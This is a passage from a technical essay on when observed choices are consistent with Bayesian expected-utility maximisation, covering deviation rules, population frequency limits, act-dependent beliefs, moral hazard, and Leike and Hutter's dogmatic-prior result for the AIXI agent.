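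But the firm could toss a coin now to decide which technology to bet on. This has an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right, while waiting pays at most 5δ. If δ is below 4/5, waiting can't be optimal, whatever the firm expects to learn. If δ is at least 4/5, waiting can be optimal, because the firm may think the technologies are equally likely to succeed and expect to find out which one will.

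### Advice that works whatever the agent knows

The coin toss is advice that an outsider could give without knowing anything about the firm's information. De Oliveira and Lamba call such advice a deviation rule, which replaces each sequence of actions the agent might follow with another sequence or a lottery over sequences. The rule must be adapted, meaning the replacement for today's action can depend only on actions up to today. "Bet now on whatever you would have bet on after waiting" is not adapted, because the firm doesn't yet know what it would have bet on.

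A sequence **a** is truly dominated if some deviation rule *D* satisfies

$$u(D(\mathbf a),\omega)>u(\mathbf a,\omega)\quad\text{and}\quad u(D(\mathbf b),\omega)\ge u(\mathbf b,\omega)$$

for every state ω and every sequence **b**. Following the rule must improve on **a** in every state without making any other sequence worse in any state. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that a sequence is unreachable exactly when it is truly dominated. With only one choice to make, this is the Wald-Pearce lemma.

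If δ is below 4/5, waiting is truly dominated by the rule "toss a coin now instead of waiting, and leave immediate bets as they are". No such rule exists for the firm that pulls back, because when it makes the first investment it doesn't yet know that it will pull back. An adapted rule that prevents the first investment also prevents the second, and a firm that would have invested twice in good conditions loses 2 by following it.

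An agent who maximizes expected utility can't produce a truly dominated sequence. If the agent's strategy sometimes led to one, applying the rule to that strategy would raise its expected utility, so the strategy wouldn't be optimal.

To prove the converse, suppose that in each period, instead of hearing the news, the agent received only an instruction to do what it would have done after hearing it. The instructions contain no information that the news didn't, so if the original strategy was optimal, following the instructions is optimal too. The observer therefore needs to consider only joint distributions of instructions and states. Any alternative to following the instructions is a deviation rule, since it specifies what to do after each instruction without knowledge of later ones.

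If a sequence is unreachable, then for every joint distribution that gives it positive probability, some deviation rule beats following the instructions. The last step is to find one rule that works for all these distributions. De Oliveira and Lamba do this with a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply directly, partly because requiring positive probability excludes the boundary of the set. In practice, a linear program can find the rule or show that none exists.

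The theorem concerns only whether a sequence could occur, so it implies little about how the agent learns. Sufficiently surprising news can move an agent from any belief that gives every state positive probability to any other such belief, so the prior doesn't matter as long as it rules out no state. The economist Andrew Caplin pointed out that an agent who breaks Bayes' rule could produce the same sequences, as long as its beliefs rule out the same states as a Bayesian's would. We can sometimes tell from one observed sequence that the agent isn't maximizing the given utility, but not whether it updates by Bayes' rule or in one of many other ways.

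The assumption that news doesn't depend on actions also matters. Suppose a firm can pay 0.5 for a survey before betting on X or Y, with no delay. If the same news arrives whether or not the firm pays, an adapted rule that skips the survey and makes the same bets gains 0.5 in every state, so paying is unreachable. If the survey itself reveals the right technology, a firm that thinks X and Y equally likely expects 4.5 from paying and 4 from betting at once. In 2023, Miltiadis Makris and Ludovic Renou extended true dominance to news that depends on actions, which gives a corresponding theorem for single sequences. De Oliveira and Lamba say it is an open question whether similar results hold for frequencies.

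### Why posteriors average to the prior

A single firm that invests and then pulls back may have had bad luck. If every firm in a large population did the same, bad luck would be a less convincing explanation, because a firm that expected bad news would not have invested.

The underlying rule is that an agent's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it thinks it is to reach each one, must average to its prior. For each state ω and signal *s*,

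$$\sum_s P(s)\,P(\omega\mid s)=\sum_s P(s,\omega)=P(\omega)$$

The walker who put rain at 30% expected to see a dark sky on 38% of mornings, which would raise her probability of rain to about 63%. A clear sky on the other 62% of mornings would lower it to about 10%. The average is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10, or 30% again. She therefore can't expect to become more confident of rain on average, though she may on a particular morning.

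Suppose now that the observer sees many agents with the same utility function and prior, that their signals are independent, and that the agents are right about how likely each signal is. The average posterior in the population must then also equal the prior. De Oliveira and Lamba show that the agents need not all receive the same kind of information. If the choice frequencies in two groups with different information are both reachable, the frequencies in the combined population are reachable too.

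The independence assumption is harder to drop. If all the firms were in the same market and heard the same good news followed by the same bad news, they could all invest and then pull back, so the observer would in effect have one sequence instead of many.

### How many firms can pull back?

With independent news, at most two-thirds of firms can invest and then pull back. Let *f* be the share that does this, and suppose the rest invest twice. Before the first round, a firm expects to lose 1 with probability *f* and to gain at most 2 with probability 1 − *f*. It could have had 0 by not investing, so

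$$-f+2(1-f)\ge 0$$

which gives *f* ≤ 2/3. If some firms don't invest at all, the same argument applies to those that do, and the share of all firms that pull back can only be smaller.

Firms can reach this limit. Suppose each project has a one-third chance of good conditions, and every firm learns the truth after the first round. One-third of the firms continue and gain 2, and two-thirds pull back and lose 1. The average payoff is 0, so investing in the first round is as good as not investing.

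De Oliveira and Lamba reach the same limit from a prior of 1/2. In their version, a firm receives good news with probability 2/3 if conditions are good and never if they are bad. One-third of all firms hear good news and become certain that conditions are good. The others lower their probability of good conditions to 1/4, at which continuing and pulling back are both worth −1. The posteriors average to the prior, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

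The same reasoning applies to an employee who keeps working on a task that turned out not to be worth starting. Suppose each round of effort lowers the employee's payoff by 2, and finishing raises it by 3. An easy task takes one round, and a hard task takes two. An employee who finishes a hard task ends up with −1, which is worse than staying idle but better than stopping after one round with −2. De Oliveira and Lamba's formula implies that at most half of employees can put in both rounds. An employee who considers the task equally likely to be easy or hard, and finds out after one round, expects to gain 1 or lose 1 with equal probability, and so breaks even on average.

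For the firms choosing between technologies, the limit depends on the discount factor. Let *q* be the share that waits and then bets on X, and suppose that every firm waits and starts with an even prior. Since X is right for only half of them, at least *q* − 1/2 of the firms must bet on X wrongly. Each wrong bet pays 2δ less than a right one, so the average payoff from waiting is at most δ(5 − 2(*q* − 1/2)). This must be at least 4, the value of betting immediately, which gives

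$$q\le 3-\frac{2}{\delta}$$

An uneven prior doesn't raise the limit, because a higher chance of X raises the value of betting on X immediately by more than it raises the value of waiting. At most half of the firms can wait and then bet on X when δ is 0.8, and at most about 78% can when δ is 0.9. In both cases, all of the firms can wait as long as enough of them then bet on Y.

### Data with and without the states

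De Oliveira and Lamba prove two general theorems about such frequencies. In the more demanding case for the observer, the data include every agent's actions but not the states. The frequencies are then unreachable exactly when some deviation rule has a positive average gain, even if one assumes the worst state for each sequence separately:

$$\sum_{\mathbf a}\bar\gamma(\mathbf a)\,\min_{\omega}\bigl[u(D(\mathbf a),\omega)-u(\mathbf a,\omega)\bigr]>0$$

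where γ̄(**a**) is the share of agents that follow **a**. Consider the rule "never invest". It gains 1 for a firm that would have pulled back and, in the worst case, loses 2 for one that would have invested twice. The average is positive when more than two-thirds pull back, as before.

If the observer also sees each agent's state, the test can use the actual states instead of assuming the worst. The frequencies are then unreachable exactly when some deviation rule raises the average payoff in the data. Suppose 60 out of 100 firms pull back and 40 invest twice. These numbers are reachable if the observer doesn't see the states. But suppose the observer learns that conditions were good for only 25 of the 40. Under the deviation rule "never invest", the 60 firms would each gain 1, the 25 would each lose 2 and the other 15 would each gain 2. The total gain is 40, so no prior and no news can explain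 the data.

The data would also be unreachable if conditions were good for more than 15 of the 60 firms that pulled back. Continuing instead of pulling back gains 3 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, so these 60 firms would have had a higher average payoff if they had all continued. They could have done so, because each firm knew when it was about to pull back.

The joint frequencies of actions and states that pass this test are single-agent versions of Bayes correlated equilibria, a concept the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris named in 2016. In their framework, an outcome is consistent with some information if an agent who is told only which action to take would want to take it. De Oliveira and Lamba extend this condition to several periods, where an agent who departs from one instruction may also change its later actions.

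### When the prior is known but the states are not

Doval and colleagues ask which priors fit the observed frequencies of actions when an agent makes a single choice after hearing some news. A prior fits when each action can be assigned a posterior at which it is the best choice, and these posteriors, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, average to the prior. They show that this condition can be written as finitely many linear inequalities.

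In one of their examples, an observer sees a judge's bail decisions but doesn't learn which defendants would have reoffended. Suppose releasing a defendant who reoffends has a utility of −3, detaining one who wouldn't have has a utility of −2, and the other two outcomes have a utility of 0. The judge should detain a defendant whose risk of reoffending is above 40%, release one whose risk is below 40%, and may do either at exactly 40%.

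Now suppose the judge detains 30% of defendants. Those detained have an average risk between 40% and 100%, and those released have an average risk between 0% and 40%. The overall risk must therefore be at least 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% and at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. If the judge knows that only 10% of defendants would reoffend, no information can explain detaining 30% of them, since the most it could explain is 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%.

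A known prior can also lower the limit on how many firms invest and then pull back. If conditions are good for 10% of firms, the limit is 20%, because each firm that gains 2 covers the losses of two others. If conditions are good for 80%, the limit is about 27%. A firm pulls back only if it believes the probability of good conditions is at most 1/4, so at least three-quarters of the firms that pull back must be in bad conditions, and only 20% of all firms are.

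### When agents are wrong about their news

All these limits on frequencies assume that the agents know how likely each signal is. Suppose every firm thinks it has a one-third chance of good conditions and expects to learn the truth after one round. If conditions are bad for every firm, all of them invest and then pull back. The observed frequency of this sequence is then 100%, above the limit of two-thirds, even though each firm has maximized its expected utility and followed Bayes' rule.

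*Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi 2021) shows that without this assumption, Bayes' rule restricts beliefs very little. An observer sees each agent's beliefs directly, before and after some news, in a population large enough to reveal the exact frequency of every posterior, but doesn't know what the news was or what the agents thought it might be. With finitely many states, any pattern of posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule as long as no agent gives positive probability to a state that had zero probability under their prior.

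In Molavi's example, agents start out giving a state a 50% chance. Afterwards, a quarter of them give it 80% and the rest are certain of it. Everyone has become more confident, which seems to violate the averaging rule. But the agents might have expected a third kind of news that never came:

| | news leading to 80% | news leading to 100% | news that never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state holds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
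| it doesn't hold | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

The entries are the probabilities the agents assigned beforehand. They assigned a probability of almost 44% to the missing news, from which they would have learned that the state didn't hold. Including that possibility, their expected posterior was 50%. The other two kinds of news can actually occur with any frequencies, because the agents were wrong about those frequencies.

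### What experimental subjects think is going on

The same difficulty affects experiments on how people learn, because an experimenter can't be sure that subjects understand the procedure as described. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on decisions under uncertainty*, prove that if subjects may understand an experiment in any way, any behavior is consistent with standard updating, including behavior that looks like overconfidence or excessive reluctance to change one's mind.

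Bayesian updating becomes testable again if the design limits what subjects can plausibly suppose. Shmaya and Yariv suggest generating the information during the experiment. If an experimenter announces that a ball drawn earlier was red, a subject might suspect that the experimenter reports only red balls. Drawing the ball in front of the subject gives them less reason to suspect this, and lets the experimenter know which signals the subject considered possible.

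When the possible signals are known, the prior must lie within the range of the posteriors they lead to. Suppose a subject who can only see a red or a blue ball starts at 50%, and would move to 60% after red and 70% after blue. No belief about how often each color occurs can make these posteriors average to 50%. A subject who would move to 60% after red and 45% after blue could still be updating correctly, if they think red has a one-third chance. But if they accept that red and blue are equally likely, the posteriors average to 52.5%, so they can't be updating correctly.

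Choices alone can reveal such a violation when utilities are fixed. Suppose the walker strictly prefers to leave the umbrella at home if she hears no forecast, but strictly prefers to carry it after either of the two forecasts she thinks she might hear. Her probability of rain is below 1/2 now and would be above 1/2 after either forecast, so the posteriors can't average to the prior.

Experimental evidence suggests that people don't always fully trust what they are told about how signals arise. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, report that 95% of subjects in an experiment by Hu (2026) behaved as though they were not completely confident in the information structure. An observer who assumes that subjects are fully confident would mistake some who follow Bayes' rule for people who violate it.

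Noor and Yang think an observer should need a plausible story before replacing the stated information structure with another. In their story, the agent gives the stated structure a weight τ and some alternative a weight 1 − τ, and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. In their example, a relative asks for money with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise, and an acquaintance asks with probability 0.0002 when in need and 0.0001 otherwise. Both are twice as likely to ask when in need, so an agent who fully trusts these figures and initially thinks the person is in need with probability 50% should move to about 67% after a request from either.

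Suppose instead that the agent assigns a 1% probability to the message being a scam, which would ask for money whether or not there was a need. After a request from the relative, the agent puts the probability of need at about 66%. After one from the acquaintance, it is only about 50.2%, because a genuine request was so unlikely that a scam is the better explanation. An observer who ignored this possibility would think the agent had hardly updated. Noor and Yang's explanation is testable because it rules out agents who respond differently to equally informative signals for any reason other than such a mixture of genuine and uninformative messages.

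### Several agents who learn together

If agents receive the same news, an observer can test their choices jointly. Suppose two walkers have the same prior and hear the same forecasts. The first walker has the first set of umbrella utilities, with a threshold of 1/2, and the second has the second set, with a threshold of 2/3. The first leaves the umbrella at home and the second carries one. Some belief explains each choice alone, but no shared belief explains both, because the first walker's choice requires a probability of rain of at most 1/2 and the second's requires at least 2/3.

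Rahul Deb and Ludovic Renou (2021) studied several agents who learn from shared information over time. According to de Oliveira and Lamba, Deb and Renou's model makes nontrivial predictions even with limited data, including in applications to discrimination and committee voting. Shared news weakens a test based on frequencies, because a whole population of firms can receive the same bad news. But when the agents have different known utilities, shared news lets the observer use several choices to infer the same belief.

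## Beliefs about what actions bring about

So far, the agent has known what each option yields in each state. Beliefs can rationalize many more choices if it doesn't. In the menu of two bets and a safe option, A pays 3 in state 1, B pays 3 in state 2, and C pays 1 in both. No belief about the state makes C best. But suppose the agent suspects that someone will rig the match against whoever bets on it, and thinks it has a 20% chance of winning whichever side it backs. Each bet is then worth 0.6, so it should take C. The two chances of winning needn't add up to 1, because one is the chance of state 1 if the agent chooses A, and the other is the chance of state 2 if it chooses B.

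### Why any action can be best

Suppose an agent's utility depends only on the outcome, the agent prefers at least one outcome to another, and it can hold any belief about which outcome each action brings about. Then for every action, some such belief makes that action the only best choice.

To prove this, pick any action *a*, and suppose the agent believes that *a* brings the best outcome and that every other action brings the worst. Then *a* has expected utility *u*(best), and every other action has the lower expected utility *u*(worst). If there is no best or worst outcome, any two outcomes with different utilities will do.

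A less extreme belief is enough. Suppose a sick person cares only about recovering and can take a tested drug, drink herbal tea or hold a lucky stone. If they think the stone has a 51% chance of curing them and the other two each have a 50% chance, they should hold the stone. Beliefs of this kind can also produce any ranking of the remedies. For example, if they think the chances are 60% for the stone, 50% for the tea and 40% for the drug, they should rank the stone first and the drug last. The same method works for any finite number of actions.

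### Eight states for three remedies

This seems to conflict with the Wald-Pearce lemma, by which no belief can rationalize a strictly dominated option. As with the walker's charm, the conflict disappears if a state lists what every action would cause. With three remedies and two outcomes, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such lists:

| would it cure? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
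| drug | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| tea | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| stone | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Only the stone works in state 7, so neither another remedy nor a lottery over the other two can beat it in every state. The same holds for the drug, which alone works in state 4, and the tea, which alone works in state 6. So no action is strictly dominated, and by the lemma each is best under some belief.

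Now suppose a doctor thinks that the illness has one of two causes, that the drug cures one and the tea cures the other, and that the stone cures neither. In the doctor's two-state table, tossing a coin between the drug and the tea gives a 50% chance of recovery in either state, and the stone gives none, so the stone is strictly dominated. But the doctor's states are columns 4 and 6 of the larger table, and using only those two means giving the other six zero probability. The patient may disagree and consider all eight states possible, with a probability of 65% for state 7 and 5% for each of the others. The stone would then have an 80% chance of working, and the drug and the tea 20% each.

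Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that one can describe any decision under uncertainty this way. If there are *m* outcomes and *n* actions, there are *mⁿ* states. A single belief over them can reproduce any separate beliefs about the actions. If *q*ₐ(*o*) is the probability that action *a* would bring outcome *o*, one can set

$$P(s)=\prod_a q_a(s(a))$$

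where *s*(*a*) is the outcome of *a* in state *s*. With chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, for example, the state in which all three remedies would work has a probability of 12%. Treating the remedies as independent is only a convenience, since the agent's choice depends on each remedy's own chance and not on how the chances are correlated.

David Lewis's dependency hypotheses are a similar idea in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes them as maximally specific propositions about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Lewis didn't think there is always a fact about what an untaken action would have caused. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows why this matters with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If neither "the agent would lose $99 by betting" nor "the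 agent would lose $100 by betting" is true, both claims have probability zero, and the bet's expected utility comes out as 0, as if it were harmless. Lewis avoided this by having each hypothesis specify the chances of the outcomes. The proof above still works, because the agent can believe that its chosen action has the highest chance of a good outcome.

### How much the finer states let in

In *States of nature and the nature of states*, Karni (2017) rebuilds Savage's omelet problem from lists of this kind. An egg broken into the bowl or the saucer can turn out good or rotten, while throwing it away has only one observable outcome, a five-egg omelet. This gives four states, and in two of them the same egg would turn out good in one container and rotten in the other. Savage's table has no such states because he assumes that inspecting an egg never goes wrong, whereas Karni lets the cook decide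 whether it can.

With the utilities used earlier, no single probability that the egg is good makes the saucer the worst of the three acts. But suppose the cook thinks the egg has a 90% chance of turning out good in the bowl and only a 10% chance in the saucer. The bowl is then worth 9, throwing the egg away is worth 6, and the saucer is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4. Letting the probability depend on the act makes all six rankings possible instead of four.

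The same freedom can explain why students in the experiment by Echenique and colleagues bet on the bag with known contents even when the other bag paid $10.50 instead of $10. A student who suspected the experimenters of cheating might think they had a 47% chance of winning with the other bag, whichever color they picked. A bet on that bag would then be worth $4.94 on average, compared with $5 for a bet on the bag with known contents.

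Schipper makes the same point about another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first preference requires red to be more likely than green, and the second requires the reverse. Schipper supposes that there are 30 balls of each color and that the agent suspects there is also a brown one, which would pay out on the bets on red and on "green or blue" but not on the other two. For a prize of $100, the bets on red and green are then worth about $34 and $33, and the bets on "green or blue" and "red or blue" about $67 and $66. It is hard to see why anyone would have such an oddly specific suspicion, and the only apparent reason to assume it is that it fits the preferences.

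Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, conclude that it means little, and perhaps nothing, to say that some model of Savage's kind fits a rational agent's choices. Savage's theorem could identify the patient's belief only from a ranking of all 256 functions from the eight states to the two outcomes, and the patient can perform only three of them. Schipper calls some of the others incoherent because they assign a state an outcome that no action could bring about in it, such as recovery in state 8. Of the 64 coherent functions, three are the remedies themselves, and only someone who knew what each remedy would do could carry out the other 61.

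Experience can't settle the matter either, because the agent sees only what its own action caused. Karni points out that a patient who has surgery at one hospital never finds out how the same operation would have gone at another. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, consider this unavoidable, since a state describes the result of every action and the agent takes only one. A patient who recovers while holding the stone learns that the state is 1, 3, 5 or 7, but not whether the drug would have worked.

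### When utility also depends on the action

Beliefs have less power if the agent cares about what it does as well as what happens. Let *u*(*a*, *o*) be the utility of taking action *a* and getting outcome *o*, and let the agent believe anything about which outcome each action brings. Then *a* is reachable exactly when

$$\max_o u(a,o)\ \ge\ \min_o u(b,o)\quad\text{for every other action } b$$

If the inequality holds, the agent can believe that *a* will bring its best outcome and every alternative its worst, which makes *a* at least as good as any of them. If it fails for some *b*, the worst outcome of *b* is better than the best outcome of *a*, so no belief can make *a* the best choice.

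This test compares *a* with one rival at a time. Lotteries don't matter here, because in one state *a* does as well as it can and every rival does as badly as it can. If a lottery beat *a* in that state, some rival in the lottery would also beat *a* there, and would therefore beat it in every state.

If the observer is sure that some actions can't lead to some outcomes, the same inequality applies to the remaining outcomes. For example, beliefs can explain why an agent takes a certain $1 over an envelope that might be empty, but not over one that the agent knows contains at least $2.

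Suppose a guest is leaving a party on a cold night and has no coat. Getting home warm has a utility of 10 and getting home frozen has a utility of 0. The guest can walk home as they are or take someone else's coat, and stealing lowers their utility by a penalty *c*. If the chance of getting home warm is *p* with the coat and *q* without it, the guest should take the coat when 10*p* − *c* ≥ 10*q*, or

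$$p-q\ \ge\ \frac{c}{10}$$

With a penalty of 9.9, stealing can still be the best choice, but only if the guest thinks the coat raises the chance of getting home warm by at least 99 percentage points. So even a penalty too small to rule out stealing limits the beliefs that could justify it. With a penalty of 10.1, stealing is worth at most −0.1 and walking home is worth at least 0, so no belief about the effects of either action makes stealing best. At exactly 10, the guest can be indifferent.

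A penalty excludes an action under every belief only if it is larger than the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the guest also cares about a stranger who might freeze to death outside, and gives that death a utility of −500. If the guest believes that only taking the coat will save the stranger, a penalty of 10.1 is far too small to exclude the theft. A penalty above 510 would exclude it, but the guest would then leave the coat even if the stranger really were dying. If outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad, no finite penalty excludes the theft under every belief.

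### When is it theft?

The guest in this example knows that the coat belongs to someone else. An observer, however, sees only a person lifting a coat off a hook. Whether this is theft depends on who owns the coat, and the guest can have beliefs about that too. If *r* is the guest's probability that the coat isn't theirs, the expected penalty is *cr*. Taking the coat is then reachable whenever

$$10-cr\ge 0$$

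for some admissible *r*. At a penalty of 10.1, a 2% chance that the coat is theirs is enough. At a penalty of 1,000, they must be at least 99% sure that it is theirs. Even an infinite penalty for theft doesn't exclude taking the coat, since the guest can be certain of owning it.

The observer can close this gap by attaching the penalty to something anyone can check, such as taking a coat without handing the attendant a ticket. If the guest knows whether they are handing over a ticket, no belief about ownership can remove the penalty. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, similarly requires that different people be able to verify any event used in a bet. These events may include the agent's own activities, such as running a mile in seven minutes.

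But the narrower rule doesn't capture what the guest cared about. It penalizes a guest who has lost their ticket for taking their own coat, but not a thief who uses a stolen ticket. The rule also works only if agents know which movements they are making. If the observer can attribute to the guest the belief that they are dreaming, or that the scrap of paper in their hand is a ticket, then taking the coat can be rationalized again.

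### Moral hazard

An observer could restore the earlier limits by ruling out beliefs in which the probabilities vary with the action. But people need such beliefs for ordinary decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. If passing is worth 10 and the effort of studying subtracts 1, studying is worse by 1 in either case. But if studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 80%, its expected value is 7, compared with 3 for not studying.

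Economists call it moral hazard when what a person stands to gain affects how they influence events. The term comes from insurance, where someone who has insured a house for more than it is worth may become careless with fire. In Drèze's example, a large prize for losing an Olympic contest might tempt an archer to miss, so the probability of losing depends on the bet.

Drèze describes a way to detect this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the archer gets the prize for winning or for losing. An archer who has no influence over the result shouldn't mind whether the toss comes before or after the contest. But suppose the archer cares only about the prize, has a 50% chance of winning when trying, and can always lose on purpose. If the toss comes first, the chance of the prize is 50% after one result and 100% after the other, or 75% on average. If the toss comes afterwards, it is 50% however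 the archer shoots. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a version of Savage's theory that requires indifference about the timing. Drèze requires only that the agent never strictly prefer the later toss. With the other usual axioms, this implies that the agent values each act *f* at

$$V(f)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]$$

where Π is a set of probability distributions that the agent can bring about. The agent picks the distribution that suits the act, so its beliefs about the states depend on which act it holds.

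Drèze's proof uses lotteries with known chances. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, studies the same rule in Savage's framework, which has no such lotteries, and shows which axioms fail. A manager bets on whether her own employee will be promoted, which she decides, and on whether a stranger's employee will be, which has a 50% chance that she can't affect. The observer sees her bets but not what she does about the promotion:

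| | both promoted | only the stranger's | only hers | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet 1 | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 |
| bet 2 | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 |
| bet 3 | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| bet 4 | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 |

If she holds bet 1, she should promote her employee, which gives her $50 or $40 with equal chances. Bet 2 gives her at best $50 or $30, so she prefers bet 1. With bet 3, she does best by not promoting, which gives her $0 or $100. With bet 4, not promoting gives her $50 or $100, so she prefers it to bet 3.

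This violates the sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same amounts if the stranger's employee isn't promoted, and so do bets 3 and 4. Changing those shared payoffs shouldn't affect which bet is better, but it changes whether she promotes her own employee, and therefore what she can expect if the stranger's employee is promoted.

Axiom P3 can fail too. The manager generally prefers $50 to nothing. But suppose a bet pays $100 if she doesn't promote her employee. She won't care whether it pays $50 or nothing if she does promote the employee, because she will withhold the promotion to get the $100.

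P4 requires that the size of the prize not affect which event an agent would rather bet on. This holds as long as her influence takes no effort. Suppose that securing the promotion takes effort she would pay $20 to avoid, and that her utility is linear in money. If the bets pay $100 for a promotion and nothing otherwise, she would rather bet on her own employee, for a net $80, than on the stranger's, for an expected $50. If they pay $50 for a promotion and $40 otherwise, she would rather bet on the stranger's employee, which is worth $45. Betting on her own is worth only $40, because the extra $10 for a promotion doesn't justify the effort.

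When influencing the outcome has no downside for the manager, her bets look exactly like those of an optimist who can't influence anything but has a range of beliefs and judges each bet by its highest expected utility. Baccelli notes that a cautious agent does the opposite and uses the lowest. Even if an observer could work out the set Π, it would describe only what the manager thinks would happen for each action she might take. It wouldn't give her view of the employee's chances apart from her own influence, which someone else would need in order to use her judgment.

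The walker can rank her nine acts in many more ways if her beliefs can depend on the act. With utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 and the same chance of rain for every act, only eight strict rankings are possible. If the chance of rain can vary freely with the act, each act can be worth anything between its lower and higher payoff. The constant act worth 1 must still come first and the constant act worth 0 last. The constant act worth 0.4 must rank above the other acts that can't be worth more than 0.4 and below those that can't be worth less. Only (0, 1) and (1, 0) can rank on either side of it. There are 48 rankings with both above it, 72 with one on each side and 48 with both below, for a total of 168. If she can also believe anything about what each act yields, all 362,880 rankings are possible.

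### When the two kinds of dependence cancel

An agent's ranking of acts doesn't reveal act-dependent beliefs when the utility lost by influencing events exactly offsets the gain from better odds. Baccelli's later paper on expected utility gives the example of an agent whose utility equals the amount of money it receives and that assigns probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% to three states. One act pays 49, 25 and 1 in these states, and another pays 2, 2 and 32. The agent considers the first as good as a certain 25 and the second as good as a certain 8.

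Another description fits the same facts. When the agent takes the first act, its probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and its utility is the square root of the money. The expected utility is

$$\frac{12\times7+17\times5+6\times1}{35}=5$$

which is the utility of a certain 25. When it takes the second act, its probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and its utility is the base-2 logarithm of the money. The expected utility is then 3, which is the utility of a certain 8. One can construct such a description for every act that doesn't pay the same in all states, so the whole ranking stays as it was and satisfies Savage's axioms.

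For each act, the new probabilities give more weight to the states in which that act has better outcomes, as they would if the agent worked to improve its odds. The more concave utility functions can represent the disutility of that work.

Fixing the utility function rules out this description. If utility always equals the amount of money, the new probabilities make the first act worth about 29 and the second worth 17, so the agent would no longer trade the first for a certain 27. Even with utility fixed, the agent's choices don't reveal some act-dependent beliefs. Probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% also make the first act worth exactly 25, so the agent could hold them whenever it considers that act and still make all the same choices.

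## Policies over a lifetime and the dogmatic prior

Any single choice can be the best one given some belief about what actions cause, but an agent that keeps acting also sees the results. A patient who expects the lucky stone to work 51% of the time will lower that estimate after it fails to cure ten illnesses. Over a long life, experience might correct such beliefs enough that an agent with fixed values could rationally behave in only a few ways.

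But an agent gets evidence only about the results of actions it takes. If it believes any break with its habits would lead to something terrible, it never breaks with them, so it never sees evidence against the belief.

### AIXI

The theory of universal agents makes this precise. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that can learn to act in almost any environment. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment is the rule that determines how likely each observation and reward is, given everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

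An agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted so that the total is finite. Dividing by the largest possible total gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the highest reward at every step. The utility function stays fixed, and the agent is uncertain only about how its surroundings will respond to its actions.

AIXI's prior gives some weight to every environment that a computer program can simulate, usually more to those with shorter programs. Averaging the environments by their weights gives a mixture, written ξ. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and always takes an action that maximizes expected value under the mixture. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so theorists use it mainly to study what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

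The walker who gives rain a probability of zero can ignore any number of black clouds, but AIXI seems to have little room to ignore evidence this way, because it gives every computable environment a probability above zero. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. For predicting a computable sequence of bits, this choice changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI's actions.

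### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ, and any small positive number ε, there is another universal mixture ξ′ that favors π in a specific sense. After any history consistent with π, if ξ gives following π an expected value above ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′. They call the prior behind ξ′ dogmatic.

The proof adds one environment, ν, to the mixture. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 forever. Since π is computable, a program can check each action against it, so ν is among the environments that a universal prior covers. The new mixture is

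$$\xi'=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,\nu+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,\xi$$

Every environment in ξ keeps some weight, so ξ′ is universal too.

Now suppose the agent has followed π through some history *h*. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the punishing environment is

$$w_\nu(h)=\frac{\nu(h)}{\nu(h)+\varepsilon\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

because ν and ξ give *h* the same probability. This is the weight ν had at the start. However long the agent follows π, it learns nothing about whether the punishment is real.

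It remains to compare the next actions. If the agent keeps following π, then ν and ξ agree about what it will get, so following π is worth the same under ξ′ as under ξ, which is more than ε. If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

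The agent therefore does strictly better to take π's action.

With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment has a weight of about 0.91, and departing from the current policy has a value of at most about 0.091. An agent that expects only 0.11 from its current policy will therefore stay with it, even if some alternative has a value of 0.99 under the original mixture.

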